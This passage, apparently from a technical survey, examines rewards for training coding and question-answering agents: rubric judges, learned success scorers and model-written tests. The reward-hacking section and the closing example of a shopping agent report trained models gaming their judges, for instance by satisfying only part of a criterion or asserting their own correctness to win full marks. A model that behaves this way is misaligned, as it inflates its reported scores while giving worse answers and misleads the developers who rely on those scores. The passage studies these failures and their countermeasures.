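| Starting model | Before | Tests only | Rubrics, 3 actions to choose from | Rubrics, 5 actions to choose from |
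|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 28.0% | 36.6% | 39.3% | 42.6% |
| Version with extra training on repair attempts by Claude | 48.0% | 46.8% | 50.6% | – |

Variants in which the judge compared stretches of five and seven steps reached 40.5% and 40.2%, respectively. With five actions to choose from, the standard model also took fewer turns per attempt on the benchmark, averaging 32.0 compared with 35.2 after training on tests only. The share of attempts with avoidable errors fell from 32.7% to 27.8%.

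The judge had a large advantage, however, because its prompt included the correct patch. It could steer the agent toward the right file, much as Claude's hints did in the study by Da and colleagues, and this may explain part of the gain credited to the rubrics. Huang and colleagues report no arm in which the judge saw either the patch or the rubrics alone. Choosing among five actions also requires generating about five times as many actions and running the judge. With the same compute, the tests-only arm could have selected its 500 examples from a much larger pool.

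Their second experiment shows that the judge doesn't have to be a better programmer than the agent. The judge solved 43% of the benchmark by itself and the agent solved 48%, but the judge's choices led to better training data than tests alone. Access to the correct patch probably helped the judge.

### Two scorers that pick the same winner

Another approach is to train a model to predict whether an attempt succeeded. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built such a scorer for repair agents in *SWE-RM*. The scorer reads the whole attempt and the patch, then outputs YES or NO for whether the agent resolved the issue. The probability of YES relative to NO gives a score between 0 and 1, so two failed attempts can earn different rewards.

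Developers often evaluate a scorer by letting it pick the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues tested two scorers that did this almost equally well, raising the solve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when the scorers were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, training improved smoothly with the first and became unstable and collapsed with the second.

In a small example of how this can happen, two of four attempts at a task succeed, and both scorers give the highest score to the same correct repair.

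| Attempt | Outcome | Scorer A | GRPO advantage | Scorer B | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Success | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.99 |
| Second | Success | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.65 |
| Third | Failure | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.55 |
| Fourth | Failure | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.11 |

The two scorers are equally good for choosing a single repair to submit, but training with scorer B makes the second correct repair much less likely and both failures more likely.

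The AUC (called AUROC for the subgoal checks) reflects this difference because it is the share of success–failure pairs in which a scorer ranks the success higher. Scorer A ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. Scorer B ranks two correctly, so its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The AUCs of the two real scorers differed by 0.095.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely scores match actual success rates. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed. If only 60% do, the gap is 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across ten score ranges, weighted by the number of attempts in each. The scorer that worked well in training had about a third of the other scorer's expected calibration error.

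Calibration probably matters less when the trainer compares attempts within a group. If a scorer rates every attempt 0.2 too high, subtracting the group mean removes the error. Miscalibration still does damage when the scorer overrates some kinds of attempt more than others, or when the trainer adds the score to a test result on a fixed scale.

The AUC is also an imperfect guide to how useful a scorer is for training. Shum and colleagues computed it over 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so most pairs consist of attempts at different tasks. A scorer could do fairly well by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks, but that doesn't help in training when all the attempts in a group are at the same task. As with the subgoal checks, the AUC doesn't measure how well the scorer ranks failed attempts against each other.

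The two scorers also differed in their training data. Both learned from 20,000 attempts, but the better scorer's data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and task collections. The other scorer's data had four failures for every success and came from one collection. The experiment shows that picking the best attempt is an inadequate test of a reward, but because the training data differed, it doesn't isolate AUC or calibration as the cause.

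### Tests, the scorer and both together

Shum and colleagues trained the final scorer on about 100,000 attempts, then used it in the reinforcement learning of a 30-billion-parameter agent. With s as the score, the combined reward is 1 + s for a patch that passes the tests, s for a finished attempt that fails them, and s − 0.5 for an attempt that never finishes. A successful attempt therefore earns between 1 and 2, and a failed one earns at most 1.

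The next table gives success rates in percent. The "weak scorer" is good at picking the best attempt but has a lower AUC and worse calibration.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 51.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Scorer only | – | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests and scorer | 54.8 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
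| Weak scorer only | – | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combination led on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified it led by 15 of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each, and Shum and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. The agent trained with the scorer alone improved faster at first than the one trained with tests alone, but it leveled off lower on that benchmark. This resembles the early lead from rewarding the fraction of tests passed in single-program coding.

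It is unclear how much of the three-point gain comes from partial credit for failures. The scorer also ranks successful attempts against one another, so it produces a signal in groups where every attempt passes. The two arms may also differ in how they penalize unfinished attempts.

Even the scorer-only results depended on tests, because the scorer learned from attempts labeled with test results. It needed a reliable final check on a large number of tasks before it could score attempts at tasks without tests. The finished scorer still ordered about 22% of success–failure pairs wrongly on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, one of the agents used to evaluate it.

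### Tests written by a model

In two more runs of their small SWE-Gym experiment, Wang and Ammanabrolu used tests written by a language model to determine the reward. The agent started at 4% and reached 7.2% with tests from CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write tests, and 9.3% with tests from GPT-4.1. It had reached 22% when the reward was the fraction of the project's own tests that passed.

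With 25 test tasks, 9.3% is a little over two successes, so the experiment can't show which model wrote better tests, or even that either set helped. The project's own tests had a larger advantage, but this may reflect more than their accuracy, because the final evaluation presumably used the same kind of tests.

The paper is also inconsistent about what it measured. Its results table lists success rates, but the SWE-Gym scores are described in the setup as "test suite passing ratios". If these are average fractions of tests passed, the run rewarded for that fraction had an advantage in the evaluation, and none of the figures is a rate of full success. The averages would also have to leave out most of the old tests, because unchanged code would otherwise score far above 4%.

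### When the judged score rises and the answers get worse

Several 2026 studies measured gaming by comparing the score used in training with an independent one. Most use medical or scientific questions that a model answers in a single response, so they show how judged criteria fail but not how often they fail with agents.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as met. They counted an acceptance as wrong only if all three models disagreed with it.

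| Training judge | Wrong share, medical questions | Wrong share, science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A rise could occur without gaming if the model satisfied the easy criteria first and left only doubtful cases for later, but then a rise should also have occurred with the stronger judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving.

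The judges mostly erred by accepting an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, inferring a statement that the answer never made, or giving credit for a related topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A checklist writer can reduce mistakes on compound criteria by splitting them into separate items.

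A better judge doesn't help with qualities that the list leaves out. Even after training with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while evaluators who didn't see it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a more extreme case in clinical consultation. Training raised coverage of the listed items by five points but lowered appropriateness, measured on criteria held out of training, by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. This happened with every random seed. Judges from two model families, shown the answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model, one family in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

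Partial credit can also lose its advantage when scores are high. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups at step 600, so the rubric score gave no signal for telling the answers in those groups apart. This happened partly because some answers earned credit by asserting that they were correct.

Agents can also learn to exploit a scoring model in this way, as Liu and colleagues' shopping agent did when the model was its only source of reward.

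### Countermeasures

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, but it costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a judge for independent evaluation that cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they could afford to run it only every 20 steps. For training, they keep the cheaper judge and randomly remove 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn reward every time. All attempts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

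The table gives the independent judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, all three runs peaked near step 200 and then lost at least 16 points by step 600, while the reward on the training criteria stayed close to its maximum.

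Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, but this did worse than leaving the weights alone. Reweighting tests in a similar way helped CodeLift and VeRPO. The results may differ because, when a judge grades the criteria, some of the disagreement within a group is judging error, which the extra weight magnifies.

Other remedies change the judge or the rubric. *OPD Before RL* regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote the text supporting each criterion, and this regrading accounted for most of the fall in scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, so it should complement methods that act during training.

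Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They let the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers when the rubric was hidden. The difference shrank as the model learned the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the independent panel's score peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer watching only that score would not have known to stop earlier.

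### When a checklist is the only reward available

For code repair, developers can use tests to determine success and a judge to assess what the tests miss, as the ByteDance and SWE-RM experiments did. When a task has no final check, the realistic alternatives to training with a judge are imitation or no further training. CM2 beat imitation by a wide margin on benchmarks its judge did not grade.

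CM2's judge may still have been a weak point. Mahmoud and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of the same size as that judge, and it wrongly accepted 37% of medical criteria and 31% of science criteria. CM2's judge has an easier task, because each checklist item states what counts as a pass and many concern visible actions, such as a particular tool call. Such items are harder to fake than a criterion like "well organized". However, a checklist based on one dialogue can reject a good alternative, and if the item is required, the rejection ends the attempt.

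Zhang and colleagues report benchmark results for the finished agent but not during training, so their study doesn't show whether the agent performed better earlier. A developer who can't check every task can often still check a small sample, using people, a program or a stronger judge, and save the model whenever its score on that sample improves. In the science experiment, the independent score peaked at 67.5 with no countermeasure, compared with about 53 at step 600 for the runs that dropped criteria.
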